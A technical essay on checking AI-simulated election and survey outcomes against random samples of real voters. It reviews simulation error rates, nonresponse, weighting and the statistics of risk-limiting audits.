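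Pew found that errors were no smaller on questions it had asked before. Its surveys contained more than 120 of these, and the average error on them was also 12 points. The polling company Verasight did find smaller errors on questions that pollsters ask often. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built the best simulation they could for Verasight and tested it on 16 political questions. It came within 2.1 points on Trump approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, about as close as a second real poll would come. The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points, and the largest was 12.8 points, on how much people had heard about recent events in Venezuela.

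Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones, but the design of this test favoured the simulation. The researchers estimated each simulated person's party, ideology and past vote from about 15,000 real interviews, then checked the simulated answers against the same pool of interviews. The model never saw the real answers to the test questions, but it worked from profiles based on recent data about the people who gave them. Organisers without such a pool would probably see larger errors.

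Adding more simulated people doesn't reduce the error much. When Morris and colleagues increased the number from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A simulation of all 200,000 voters in the example has no sampling error, but it can still be wrong by 10 points because the model makes the same mistake about thousands of people.

A simulation is most likely to get the winner wrong on new questions. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes an earlier Verasight test in which 1,500 real respondents and a set of simulated ones answered a question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. The simulated respondents favoured limiting the rules by 59 percent to 41, but the real ones opposed it by 43 percent to 28. The other 29 percent of real respondents didn't know, an answer no simulated respondent gave. Among real respondents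 with an opinion, support was about 39 percent, so the simulated share was 20 points too high.

Gallup has published a more favourable account, but without error figures. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe a partnership with Simile, a company that builds simulated respondents. About 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews, starting in the autumn of 2025. A model then used each person's interview and survey answers to simulate their answers to new questions. The simulated totals were "close enough" to the human ones for Gallup to continue, particularly on topics close to those of the interviews. Long interviews may well produce better simulations than lists of traits. Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates, and an auditor can't use this result to plan an audit until Gallup publishes the size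 of the errors.

Errors also depend on the model. When Pew repeated part of its January survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the model made the public look more extreme than it is, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had made it look more moderate. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists questions on which only one model came within 5 points of the real result. If organisers switch models, an error rate they measured with the old one may no longer apply.

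### Why past elections flatter a model

The idea of simulating respondents this way became popular with *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had a language model predict how each had voted between 2012 and 2020. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that the simulated votes matched the reported ones 90 percent of the time. But in 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied much less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

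A test on a past election can't distinguish a model's skill at simulating voters from its memory of published results. If developers collected the training text after the election, it probably contains the overall result, the result in each state, and articles about how women, graduates or Catholics voted. The model can then produce totals close to the real ones by making about the right proportion of each group vote for each candidate, even without information about how any particular person voted. Organisers would want to simulate votes that haven't happened yet, for which nobody has published those figures.

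Several favourable results come from elections whose outcomes may have been in the models' training data. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), some models came about as close to the result of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election as late polls had. The researchers also measured how well the models could recall the result, a sensible check that any such test could include. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) used the 2017 German election and warns that the results were probably in its models' training data. The models' unaided predictions were inaccurate enough to suggest that this didn't help much, but the paper still recommends testing on elections held after the training data ends.

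Verasight ran a test of that kind on 14 competitive Senate races in November 2026. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a model of the electorate that it had adjusted to the 2024 results and to recent figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them, and the polling averages from the same day, with preliminary returns:

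| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

A root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. In a race between two candidates, each point that moves from one to the other changes the margin by two, so 8.3 points on the margin is about 4.2 points on the share. The simulation did slightly worse than the polls, and a difference of one winner in 14 could easily be chance. If Verasight had known and subtracted each method's average lean, the typical errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points.

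However, the lean can go either way, and nobody knows which beforehand. Jonaitis and colleagues simulated one week of polling for the 2026 House elections, using personas with invented biographies, memories of major events and, for some of them, recent news. Their personas favoured the Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. A simpler version that used only demographics had been less favourable to the Democrats than the polls were, so the added detail moved the estimate towards the polling average and then well past it. Part of the gap may be the polls' own error, since the comparison is with other polls and not the election result. Verasight's Senate polls also underestimated the Democrats.

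In another test, adding detail to the profiles made the predictions less accurate. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, simulated the 2024 presidential vote in nine states with a model whose training data ended in June 2024, before the election. With only race, age and sex in the profiles, the model picked the right winner in eight states, though six of the nine were safe for one party and so easy to predict. When the profiles also included jobs, incomes and family details that another model had made up, it picked the right winner in only five. In California, 98.2 percent of the personas voted for Kamala Harris, who actually received 58.7 percent of the vote.

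### How often individual votes are wrong

The individual error rate depends mostly on whether the profile contains information that closely predicts the vote. In *Out of One, Many*, about 10 percent of the simulated votes were wrong. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used the same academic survey for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, with each voter's party and ideology in the profile, and 15.5 percent of the simulated votes were wrong. In Morris's test with 1,500 respondents, the model misclassified about 20 percent of Trump's supporters and about 20 percent of his opponents. These errors largely cancelled, so simulated approval was only 3 points too low.

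Predictions are much less accurate when the model isn't told each person's party. Li and Yao gave GPT-4.1 the education, income, race and other traits of 2,882 real people, but not their party, and 39 percent of its predictions for the 2024 election were wrong. Answering "Harris" every time would have gotten 47 percent wrong. A logistic regression, which estimates the weight of each trait from real votes, got 35 percent wrong.

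*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes a similar comparison for attitudes rather than votes. Four models predicted individual answers to ten questions from an American social survey and were wrong 41 to 50 percent of the time, even though the profiles included party and political views. A lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics was wrong 41 percent of the time. On values questions from a 63-country survey, many of which had long answer scales, the models were wrong 72 to 83 percent of the time and the table about 61 percent. The larger models did not beat the table either.

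The same models were much better at reproducing the spread of answers in the whole group, especially when the prompt asked for a probability for each answer rather than a single choice. Organisers who care only about the total should ask for probabilities. If they also want to compare individual votes, they should first check whether the model does better than a simple table, which takes very little effort to run once they have the survey data.

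Published accuracy figures can also look better when researchers leave some people out. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) defines individual accuracy as the share of simulated votes that match the reported ones, but excludes everyone who voted for a third party or did not vote. The electoral register in the example includes such people, and a model that always produces a vote for or against is wrong about everyone who would abstain.

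### Ballots with many options

The 363 real-world elections that Majumdar and colleagues say they cover are combinations of model, profile, ballot format and counting rule. The human votes come only from the three presidential elections and the participatory budget in Aarau. For Aarau, the researchers used both a survey in which 3,314 people chose among five hypothetical projects and the actual vote on 33 projects, for which they had the profiles of 505 voters.

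They measured agreement by comparing options in pairs. If a voter approves project A and not project C, the voter prefers A to C, and the model scores a match if its ballot also puts A above C. Pairs that the voter leaves tied don't count. Suppose a voter approves A and B out of five projects, A to E, and the model approves A and C. The voter's ballot contains six preferences, since A and B each beat C, D and E. The model's ballot agrees with two of them, A over D and A over E. Half of the model's approvals are right, but the agreement is 33 percent. When voters choose between two candidates, there is only one pair, so the measure is the same as ordinary accuracy.

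Average agreement was 84.5 percent in the presidential elections, 28 percent in the survey with five projects and 5.68 percent in the actual vote on 33 projects. The last figure is about as low as random guessing would give. If the score is the share of the voter's preferences that the model matches, a program that approved three of the 33 projects at random would score about 8.5 percent against a voter who also approved three.

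Agreement on the winning projects was much higher, averaging 69.9 percent under equal shares and a related rule that also tries to represent different groups fairly. It was lower under the rule that funds the most popular projects. Individual errors cancel in the total, as in a yes-or-no vote. Cheap projects also need little support under equal shares, so many of them win whichever ballots are counted. Majumdar and colleagues found that 84 percent of the winners stayed the same when 80 percent of the voters abstained.

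An auditor can't treat 69.9 percent as a pass, because it means the simulated and real lists of winners differ. A claim that these particular projects win is false if any of them loses.

This work used six old models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. The presidential simulations used only three of them. Current models may do better on complicated ballots, but a small neural network trained on the voters' traits slightly outperformed all six, which suggests that the profiles contained too little information about which projects people wanted.

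### Choosing the planning values

In the example, the simulated vote is 5 points above one half. If the simulation is typically off by 4.2 points, as in the Senate races, and is as likely to be too high as too low, the proposal would fail in the real vote about one time in nine. With an average error of 12 points, as in Pew's surveys, it would fail more than one time in three. Both figures assume that errors follow a bell curve. They give the organisers an idea of how likely they are to pay for a sample that can't confirm the outcome, but they don't replace an audit.

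If the organisers have tested the same model on similar people and a similar question, they can use their own values instead of those in the table. Otherwise, the table gives reasonable starting points. Its values are typical errors, so the actual error can be larger. The 50 percent for new questions is a precaution, because few studies have measured individual errors on such questions.

| Kind of vote | Error in the share | Individual votes wrong | Sources |
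|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties or candidates, with party in the profile | 4 to 5 points | 15 to 20 percent | Verasight; Jonaitis and colleagues; Majumdar and colleagues; Morris |
| Familiar policy question | 7 to 12 points | 40 to 50 percent | Morris and colleagues; Pew Research Center; Chen and colleagues |
| New question | 20 points | 50 percent | Morris for the share |
| Choice among many projects | No reliable value | More than 70 percent of preferences unmatched | Majumdar and colleagues |

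## Drawing the sample of real voters, and what refusals do to the guarantee

Once the organisers have fixed their claim and estimated how far off the simulation may be, they can draw voters' names at random, just as election officials draw ballots. An election auditor can read nearly every ballot in the sample, but most people who get a survey request never answer it. This nonresponse can undo the guarantee behind the risk limit, even if the sample was drawn perfectly.

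### Which list to draw from

For a claim about 200,000 registered voters, the best list to sample from is the electoral register, because it contains exactly the people in the claim. Pollsters often use such lists. For a national poll in April 2026, Fox News (2026) picked telephone numbers at random from a national voter file and reached 1,001 registered voters by phone or text message. A person without a number on file can't be selected this way. If 60,000 of the 200,000 had no number, the organisers would have to write to them or treat them as people who did not answer.

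Where there is no register, the organisers can use a list of addresses. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) cites an estimate that the US Postal Service's list covers 90 to 98 percent of the population. A letter reaches a household, so Pew asks the adult with the next birthday to respond. Someone who lives alone is then twice as likely to be asked as someone who lives with one other adult, and the organisers have to correct for this. The list also includes the homes of people who aren't registered to vote.

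A probability panel is a group of people whom a polling organisation recruited at random and surveys regularly. It is quick to use, but a national panel has only a few members in any one district.

People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel. In their German pilot, Romberg and colleagues invited 6,032 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted responses until they had about 1,200. They warn that Prolific users are likely to be younger, further to the left and better educated than the population. Most voters have no chance of getting into such a sample, so the organisers can't calculate a risk limit from it. They can still use an opt-in panel to develop the simulation.

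### Drawing the names and finding their twins

The organisers number everyone on the register from 1 to 200,000 and draw the names with a public dice roll, as Colorado does with ballots. Everyone they draw stays in the sample, whether or not they answer. If interviewers instead replace each person who refuses with the next willing person, they may end up with 400 answers from 400 people and no sign that thousands refused.

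For a comparison audit, the organisers also have to match each sampled person to their simulated vote. They can do this through the register number, and should do so before the person's answer arrives. Otherwise, a staff member who finds two people with the same name on the list could pick the one whose simulated vote fits better. Pew Research Center also matched the questionnaires, giving each digital twin the same version as its human counterpart, in the same language, with the questions and options in the same order.

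Pew had a long survey record for everyone it simulated. But the organisers in the example have to simulate the whole register, including people they know little about beyond an age and an address. A test on well-documented panel members is a poor guide to the simulation's accuracy for people like these.

The interviewer should ask for the person's vote without mentioning the simulated one. Romberg and colleagues propose showing participants some of the model's answers and asking them to assess these instead of answering from scratch. This is less work for participants, but in an audit they might accept a suggested answer they would not have given themselves.

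### Keeping the audit apart from the simulation

Suppose the developers adjust their model until it reproduces the real votes of 500 residents, and then audit it with the same 500. Every simulated vote in the audit will match, even if the model is wrong about half of the other 199,500 people. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that information from the test has got into the model.

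Pew avoided most of this risk by trying out model settings only on its January survey, so the January error is the least independent of the three. Romberg and colleagues plan to test their models on unpublished survey data because it can't be in the training text.

Leakage can also occur in the statistical analysis, when the same answers are used both to fit a correction and to calculate the corrected result. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) cite a result by Song and colleagues in which this reduced the share of confidence intervals containing the true value from 90 to 47 percent. Tigre and Souto instead split the people into groups and correct each group with a model fitted to the others.

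If the organisers follow Colorado's order and commit to the file of simulated votes before they draw any names, answers from the audit can't influence the file. The 500 residents can stay in the draw, but any who are selected have to answer again. The 500 make up one in 400 of the register and will make up about one in 400 of the sample, so they can't make the simulation look much better than it is.

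### Counting every refusal as a vote against

Election auditors sometimes fail to find a ballot too. They work from a manifest, which lists the containers of ballots and the number in each, and they may end up looking for the 142nd ballot in a box that holds only 140. Bañuelos and Stark (2018), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, have auditors count the missing ballot as whatever would hurt the reported winner most. In a polling audit, they count it as a vote for every loser, even if the election rules would not allow so many votes on one ballot. In a comparison audit, they count it as the largest possible overstatement.

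The auditors need only an upper limit on the number of ballots. Suppose the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and the auditors are sure there are no more than 24,000. They draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat every number above 22,371 as a missing ballot.

The substitute is never better for the reported winner than the ballot it replaces, so the measured risk is at least as high as it would have been with a complete set of ballots, and the risk limit still holds. Bañuelos and Stark found it surprising that the auditors don't have to subtract all the missing ballots from the margin beforehand. The auditors only need to penalise the ones they draw and can't find.

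A sampled person who doesn't answer is like a ballot that isn't in its box. In the scoring for the yes-or-no vote, a vote for the proposal scores 1 and a vote against scores 0, so under the strict rule a refusal also scores 0. If r is the response rate and s is the share of respondents who support the proposal, and nobody abstains, the average score is r × s. The organisers can confirm the proposal only if

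r × s > ½, which means r > 1 / (2s).

If 55 percent of respondents support the proposal, the organisers need a response rate above about 91 percent to confirm it. With 75 percent support, they need a rate above about 67 percent. If fewer than half of the people answer, the organisers can't confirm the proposal even if every respondent supports it. These figures assume a sample so large that chance plays no part, and a real sample needs a somewhat higher response rate.

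A milder score for refusers would invalidate the audit, even though it would be easy to justify. If the organisers counted refusers as abstainers, with a score of ½, the majority among respondents would always decide the result, however few people had answered. If they filled in each refuser's simulated vote, they would be using the simulation to check itself. A score of ½ is right only when the organisers know that a person would add to neither side, for example because the person has died.

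### Response rates in good surveys

Surveys of the general public have much lower response rates. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reported a response rate of 30 percent for a survey that took nearly five months. Pew sent letters to 19,860 randomly chosen addresses, with two dollar bills visible through the envelope. It later sent households that hadn't responded a paper questionnaire with a five-dollar bill. The 5,511 people who took part each received another ten dollars. Under the strict rule, the highest average score such a survey could reach is 0.30, so it could not confirm a majority for anything.

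The response rate of a single panel survey supports claims only about the panel's own members; for claims about the wider population, the cumulative rate is the right one, because it also counts people lost before the survey. In August 2026, 92 percent of the members whom Pew Research Center sampled from its American Trends Panel answered the survey, which looks like just enough to confirm a proposal with 55 percent support. But only 12 percent of the people Pew had originally approached answered the recruitment survey. Of those Pew then invited to join the panel, 74 percent agreed, and 40 percent of these were still active by August. Multiplying all four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent.

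AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 7.4 percent for another panel. Telephone polls can have even lower rates. A New York Times/Siena College poll in the summer of 2024 tried to reach more than 113,000 voters to get 1,532 interviews, a response rate of about 1.4 percent.

The strict rule can still work in a small group whose members know the organisers. Suppose a club draws 150 of its 300 members and 144 answer, 100 for the proposal and 44 against. Counting the six who did not answer as opponents gives an average score of 0.67, well above one half.

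### How different the nonrespondents would have to be

When too few people answer, the organisers can make a sensitivity statement, which gives the difference between respondents and nonrespondents that would overturn the result. Let g be the number of points by which nonrespondents are less favourable than respondents. Support in the whole population is then s − (1 − r) × g, and the majority disappears when

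g = (s − ½) / (1 − r).

With 55 percent support and a 5 percent response rate, g is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 points. The proposal would lose its majority if support were 55 percent among those who answered and 49.7 percent among everyone else.

| Support among respondents | Response rate needed under the strict rule | Difference that removes the majority at 30 percent response | The same at 5 percent response |
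|---|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 91 percent | 7.1 points | 5.3 points |
| 60 percent | 83 percent | 14.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 75 percent | 67 percent | 35.7 points | 26.3 points |

Raising the response rate from 5 to 30 percent would take a lot of money and patience, but for a proposal with 55 percent support it would add less than 2 points of protection, because most of the population would still not have answered. A larger lead adds much more protection than this increase in the response rate.

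The table leaves out the sample's random error. Suppose 1,000 people answer and 55 percent of them support the proposal. The organisers can then say, at a 5 percent risk limit, that support among the kind of people who answer is above about 52.4 percent. If the response rate is 5 percent, they can honestly announce only that the proposal passes unless nonrespondents are at least 2.5 points less favourable than respondents. This is weaker than a confirmation, because the answers contain no information about the size of that difference.

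*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) works through the same problem for the New York Times/Siena poll. Among respondents who named Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4 percent chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. The paper replaces this with a total margin of error, which combines random error with the largest bias the pollster can't rule out. If the pollster knows nothing about the nonrespondents, the best estimate is 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would not narrow this range.

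The range is useful only if the pollster makes assumptions about nonrespondents. If between 30 and 70 percent of them prefer Trump, the total margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If they are between 0 and 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents, the estimate is 49.5 percent, plus or minus 5.1, and Trump no longer has a lead. These assumptions are judgments, as is any limit the organisers place on g.

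Past polling errors give some idea of how large an error is plausible. In Verasight's comparison for the 2026 Senate races, the polling averages typically missed the margin by 6.4 points, or about 3.2 points on a candidate's share. If such errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a poll will overstate a given candidate's share by 5 points or more about one time in 17. That is slightly more often than a 5 percent risk limit allows, so even a very large poll showing a candidate at 55 percent would narrowly fail to meet the limit. The estimate is based on only 14 races and includes errors from causes other than nonresponse.

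The subject of the survey can also affect who answers. In the German pilot, people who said they would probably join a panel that mixes human and AI answers had a better opinion of AI than those who wouldn't. They also placed themselves 0.6 points further to the right on an 11-point scale. If voters know the survey is checking an AI simulation, those who dislike AI may refuse more often, which could bias the result if they also vote differently.

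The organisers can look for evidence of how nonrespondents' preferences differ from respondents'. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which uses election polling as an example, discusses combining follow-up studies of nonrespondents with election results for this purpose. The organisers could pick 100 nonrespondents at random and visit them at home. They have to count anyone who still refuses as unknown.

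### What weighting repairs

Pollsters usually deal with nonresponse by weighting, which means giving more influence to people from groups that answered less often. Suppose half of the voters are under 50, but only 30 percent of the respondents are. Among respondents, 70 percent of the younger group and 40 percent of the older group support the proposal. The raw result is 49 percent in favour. If each age group counts as half of the total, the result is 55 percent.

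This is correct if the younger people who answered think like the younger people who didn't, and the same holds for the older people. If support among younger nonrespondents is really 60 percent and hardly anyone answered, the true figure is close to 50 percent. Weighting can't reveal this, because it uses only respondents' answers. Dominitz and Manski show that if nothing is known about nonrespondents within each group, weighting doesn't narrow the worst-case range.

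In practice, weighting often helps. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, reweighted two state polls from October 2020 by age, gender, race, education, party and whether people were born-again Christians. In Michigan, this cut Biden's lead from 7.3 points to 4.6, and he won the state by 2.8. In North Carolina, it turned a Biden lead of 0.7 points into a Trump lead of 0.4, and Trump won by 1.4. Weighting removed roughly half of the error in both states. The remaining errors were smaller than the standard errors of about 2.6 points, so they may have been due to chance.

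But pollsters can only weight by what they know about the population. Many polls in 2016 went wrong because they didn't weight properly by education. Pollsters fixed this, but in 2020 the national polls still had some of their largest errors in 40 years. Hartman and Huang cite an inquiry that attributed the 2020 errors to differences the pollsters couldn't observe.

Their own method estimates how strong such a hidden difference would have to be. The bias that remains after weighting is

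ρ × √(variance of the answers × variance of the weights × R² / (1 − R²)).

Here R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that the pollster's weights miss, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the weights and the answers. A hidden trait biases the estimate only if it affects both who responds and how they vote. To erase Biden's lead in the Michigan poll, the errors in the weights would have to account for 11 percent of the variation in both the ideal weights and the votes. In North Carolina, 1 percent would have been enough to change the predicted winner. Hartman and Huang also tested whether interest in politics was such a trait. When they varied the share of very interested voters in Michigan from 0 to 100 percent, the estimate hardly changed.

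Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few respondents represent many people. The 5,511 interviews in Pew's address-based survey give estimates about as precise as 2,994 interviews from a simple random sample would.

The simulated votes can help with nonresponse too, but only under a similar assumption. Tigre and Souto combine a model of who responds with a model of what people answer, and use the simulated answer as a predictor in both. This requires a complete record of whom the researchers invited and who responded. In simulations where nonresponse depended only on facts in that record, the bias stayed below 0.03 as long as one of the two models was right. When willingness to respond depended on the answer itself, the bias was about 0.23, and almost none of the 95 percent intervals contained the true value.

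### Answers that a model completed

Some respondents let an AI system answer for them. This is worse in an audit than an ordinary careless answer, because the organisers would be checking one model's output against another's. Suppose 49 percent of the real respondents support the proposal, but 6 percent of all the answers come from a model that always chooses "for". The sample would then show 52 percent in favour.

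Researchers disagree about how common this is, and their evidence comes from online survey platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that concluded chatbots were not yet doing so. Two of the study's researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to detect AI. But 2.4 percent of people who took the tests in person also failed, so some of these failures are false alarms.

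Some participants also admit to using AI. In the German pilot, 6 percent said they usually let AI write or choose answers in their work on Prolific. Stanford's business school describes a survey in which about a third of Prolific users had used a language model for open-ended questions, often for help expressing their thoughts. Someone who does this may still hold the opinion in the answer, and a yes-or-no vote requires little writing.

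The organisers can reduce the problem by drawing the sample from the register and letting people answer on paper or by telephone. Nearly half the respondents in Pew's address-based survey returned a paper questionnaire. The organisers can also count answers that look automated as refusals, if they decide which ones those are before seeing the votes.

### Stated votes and cast votes

The interviewer records what a person says they would do, but the person may later vote differently or stay at home. Pollsters can check afterwards whether someone voted, but not whom they voted for, because the ballot is secret. For its weighting, Pew counts a panel member as a 2024 voter only if a national voter registry confirms that they voted.

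Turnout is also hard to predict. *Why the 2026 midterms will be uniquely difficult for polls* (Dimock, 2026) pointed to uncertainty about mail-in ballots, new election laws in some states and redrawn districts that left voters unsure who was on their ballot. A simulated election has the same difficulty, and an audit that relies on people's intentions can't remove it.

Undecided people can make a lead impossible to confirm under the strict rule, even when everyone responds. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 49 percent chose Trump, 41 percent chose Biden and 10 percent didn't know or wouldn't say. If all of that 10 percent had gone to Biden, he would have won 51 to 49, so the strict rule could not have confirmed Trump's 8-point lead.

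The organisers can avoid most of these problems by claiming only that registered voters favour the proposal, not that it would win a referendum.

### An audit inherits the faults of its record

Georgia counted its ballots by hand after the 2020 presidential election, and officials announced that this audit had confirmed Biden's victory. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, Stark (2024) found no sign of widespread fraud but argued that the audit couldn't show who had won because the state had no trustworthy record of the votes. In-person voters had to use machines that printed their choices, and voters rarely check such printouts, so even a perfect hand count would repeat any misprints that voters missed.

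The record also had gaps and duplicates. In Fulton County, which includes Atlanta, the reported audit totals left out at least 11 batches with more than 3,900 votes. Biden's statewide lead was less than 12,000 votes. Two batches in the machine recount began with the same 214 printed ballots in the same order, because staff had scanned them twice.

A survey can go wrong in the same ways. Someone may answer twice, or an interviewer may forget to enter a response. A model may answer in a person's place, much as a faulty machine would print the wrong vote. The statistical test counts every recorded response as a real vote, and a larger sample doesn't correct these errors.

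Stark argues that the manifest has to come from a physical inventory of the ballots, because auditors who took it from the voting system would be using the system to check itself. For the same reason, the organisers should draw names from the register rather than from the file of simulated votes. If the software skipped 12,000 people with incomplete profiles, a sample drawn from that file could never include them.

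The organisers should also account for every name they draw. Pew did this in its August survey. It sampled 5,602 panel members, of whom 5,166 completed the survey, 128 refused or broke off, and 305 never responded. Pew removed the other 3 for poor-quality answers. By contrast, Fulton County did not explain why its two machine counts differed by 851 ballots.

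## Testing the outcome with the real votes alone

The simplest check on a simulated outcome is a polling audit, which uses only the sampled people's real answers and ignores the model's predictions for them. The auditor reads the answers one at a time and keeps a running score of the evidence that the proposal passes. If the score gets high enough, the organisers can announce that it passes. The examples below assume that everyone in the sample answers. If someone refuses, the strict rule requires the auditor to count that as a vote against.

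### A bet against "the outcome is wrong"

The hypothesis to reject is that the proposal would get at most half of the votes. Anyone who believes this should be willing to take bets on each answer at even odds, because they think "for" is no more likely than "against". A gambler who bets at those odds starts with 1 unit of money and, before each answer, stakes a tenth of their current money on "for". Their money grows by a tenth if the person supports the proposal, shrinks by a tenth if the person opposes it, and stays the same if the person abstains. The auditor confirms the outcome once the gambler's money reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 units at 5 percent.

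The size of the stake comes from the simulation. If p is the simulated share, the gambler stakes 2p − 1 of their money, which is the simulated margin. Each vote for the proposal then multiplies the money by 2p and each vote against multiplies it by 2(1 − p). With a simulated share of 55 percent, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9. The first six answers might go like this:

| Answer | Vote | Factor | Gambler's money |
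|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.000 |
| 1 | For | 1.1 | 1.100 |
| 2 | Against | 0.9 | 0.990 |
| 3 | For | 1.1 | 1.089 |
| 4 | For | 1.1 | 1.198 |
| 5 | Against | 0.9 | 1.078 |
| 6 | For | 1.1 | 1.186 |

Four of the six people support the proposal, but the gambler has made less than a fifth of a unit. Even if everyone were in favour, it would take 32 answers to reach 20 units. The money reaches 20 when the number of supporters is at least 52.5 percent of the votes read so far, plus about 15, so the auditor can count supporters instead of multiplying after each vote. After 600 votes, the gambler needs 330 supporters.

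The gambler's money also shows how many times more likely the answers are if 55 percent of the voters support the proposal than if exactly half do. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain a large family of statistical tests in this way in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. A gambler who gets rich at the odds a hypothesis implies has given good evidence that the odds, and so the hypothesis, are wrong.

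### Why a wrong outcome seldom reaches 20

Suppose the proposal would really fail or tie, so that its true share q is at most one half. The proof that the gambler then has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20 takes four steps:

1. On average, each vote multiplies the money by 1.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 + 0.2q, which is at most 1. The gambler can't expect to gain on any bet, whatever has happened so far.
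2. Let the gambler stop on reaching 20, or after the last answer if that never happens. Since no single bet is favourable, the average amount they end up with is at most 1.
3. Let P be the chance of reaching 20. When the gambler gets there, they end with at least 20. Otherwise they end with at least 0, because they never stake more than they have. The average final amount is therefore at least 20P.
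4. So 20P is at most 1, and P is at most 1/20.

This is a case of Ville's inequality. The bound doesn't depend on the number of answers, so the auditor can check the score after every answer. The proof also doesn't assume that the simulated share is accurate. Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, include the same condition in their definition of an audit, which may use the reported tally to save work but must keep its guarantee even if the tally is wrong.

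The first step applies when the auditor draws each name from the whole register, so the same person could come up twice. In a small group it makes more sense to ask each person only once, but the odds then have to change as the sample grows. In *RiLACS*, Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) replace the one half in the bet with c, the average score the remaining people would have if the whole vote were a tie. The factor for a score of x becomes 1 + 0.2(x − c).

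Suppose 40 of the first 60 people in a club of 300 are for the proposal. If the whole club were tied, 110 of the other 240 would be for it, so c is 0.458. The next vote in favour multiplies the money by 1.108 and the next vote against by 0.908, both slightly better for the gambler than before. With 200,000 voters and a sample of a few hundred, this correction makes little difference.

### Betting on the simulated share, or learning as the votes come in

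In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) introduced an election audit that bets on the reported share throughout. They calculated that confirming the winner in 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 would have taken a median of 307 ballots per state. The bet is usually a good one because voting machines usually report shares that are nearly right, but simulated shares can be many points off.

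A stake that is too large can prevent the auditor from confirming a true winner. The gambler's money tends to shrink if the real lead is less than roughly half the simulated one. With a simulated share of 55 percent, this happens when real support is below 52.5 percent. If real support is 52 percent, the proposal passes, but BRAVO has only about a 55 percent chance of confirming it, however many people answer. If the simulated share is 65 percent and the real one is 55, the chance is about one in three. An error of 10 points is not unusual for a policy question.

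A simulated share that is too low does less damage. If real support is 60 percent and the gambler bets on 55, the audit takes about 200 answers on average instead of 150. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also found that small errors in the reported totals had little effect on a similar method, but larger ones could make the audit much longer.

Stark's method in *ALPHA* (2022) adjusts the bet as the votes come in. Before each answer, the auditor estimates the real share by combining the simulated share with the answers so far, then sets the stake to match. Suppose the auditor gives the simulation the weight of 100 answers, 55 of them in favour. If 104 of the first 200 real voters support the proposal, the estimate is

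(55 + 104) / (100 + 200) = 53 percent,

and the gambler stakes 6 percent of their money on the next answer instead of 10. The auditor keeps the estimate above one half, so that the gambler never bets on "against". The proof still works, because the auditor sets each stake before seeing the answer it applies to.

The gambler can also divide the starting money among several bets. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use a fine grid of stakes, but three are enough to show the idea. The gambler bets a third of a unit on each of the shares 52, 55 and 60 percent and adds up the results. If one of these is the real share, that third has to grow 60-fold for the total to reach 20 without counting the other two bets. This takes about 37 percent more answers on average than betting everything on the real share from the start. That increase is acceptable for most simulated votes, and either ALPHA or a divided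 bet seems a better choice than BRAVO.

### How many people the audit needs

Each answer adds some amount to the natural logarithm of the gambler's money, and the auditor needs a total of ln(1/α), where α is the risk limit. If the average gain per answer is g, the audit needs roughly ln(1/α) / g answers. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) proves that an audit with a constant bet needs at least this many answers on average, and that the estimate becomes more accurate as the risk limit gets stricter.

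With the best stake, g is about d² / (2σ²). Here d is the amount by which the real average score exceeds one half, and σ² is the variance of the scores. The approximate sample size is therefore

n ≈ 2σ² × ln(1/α) / d².

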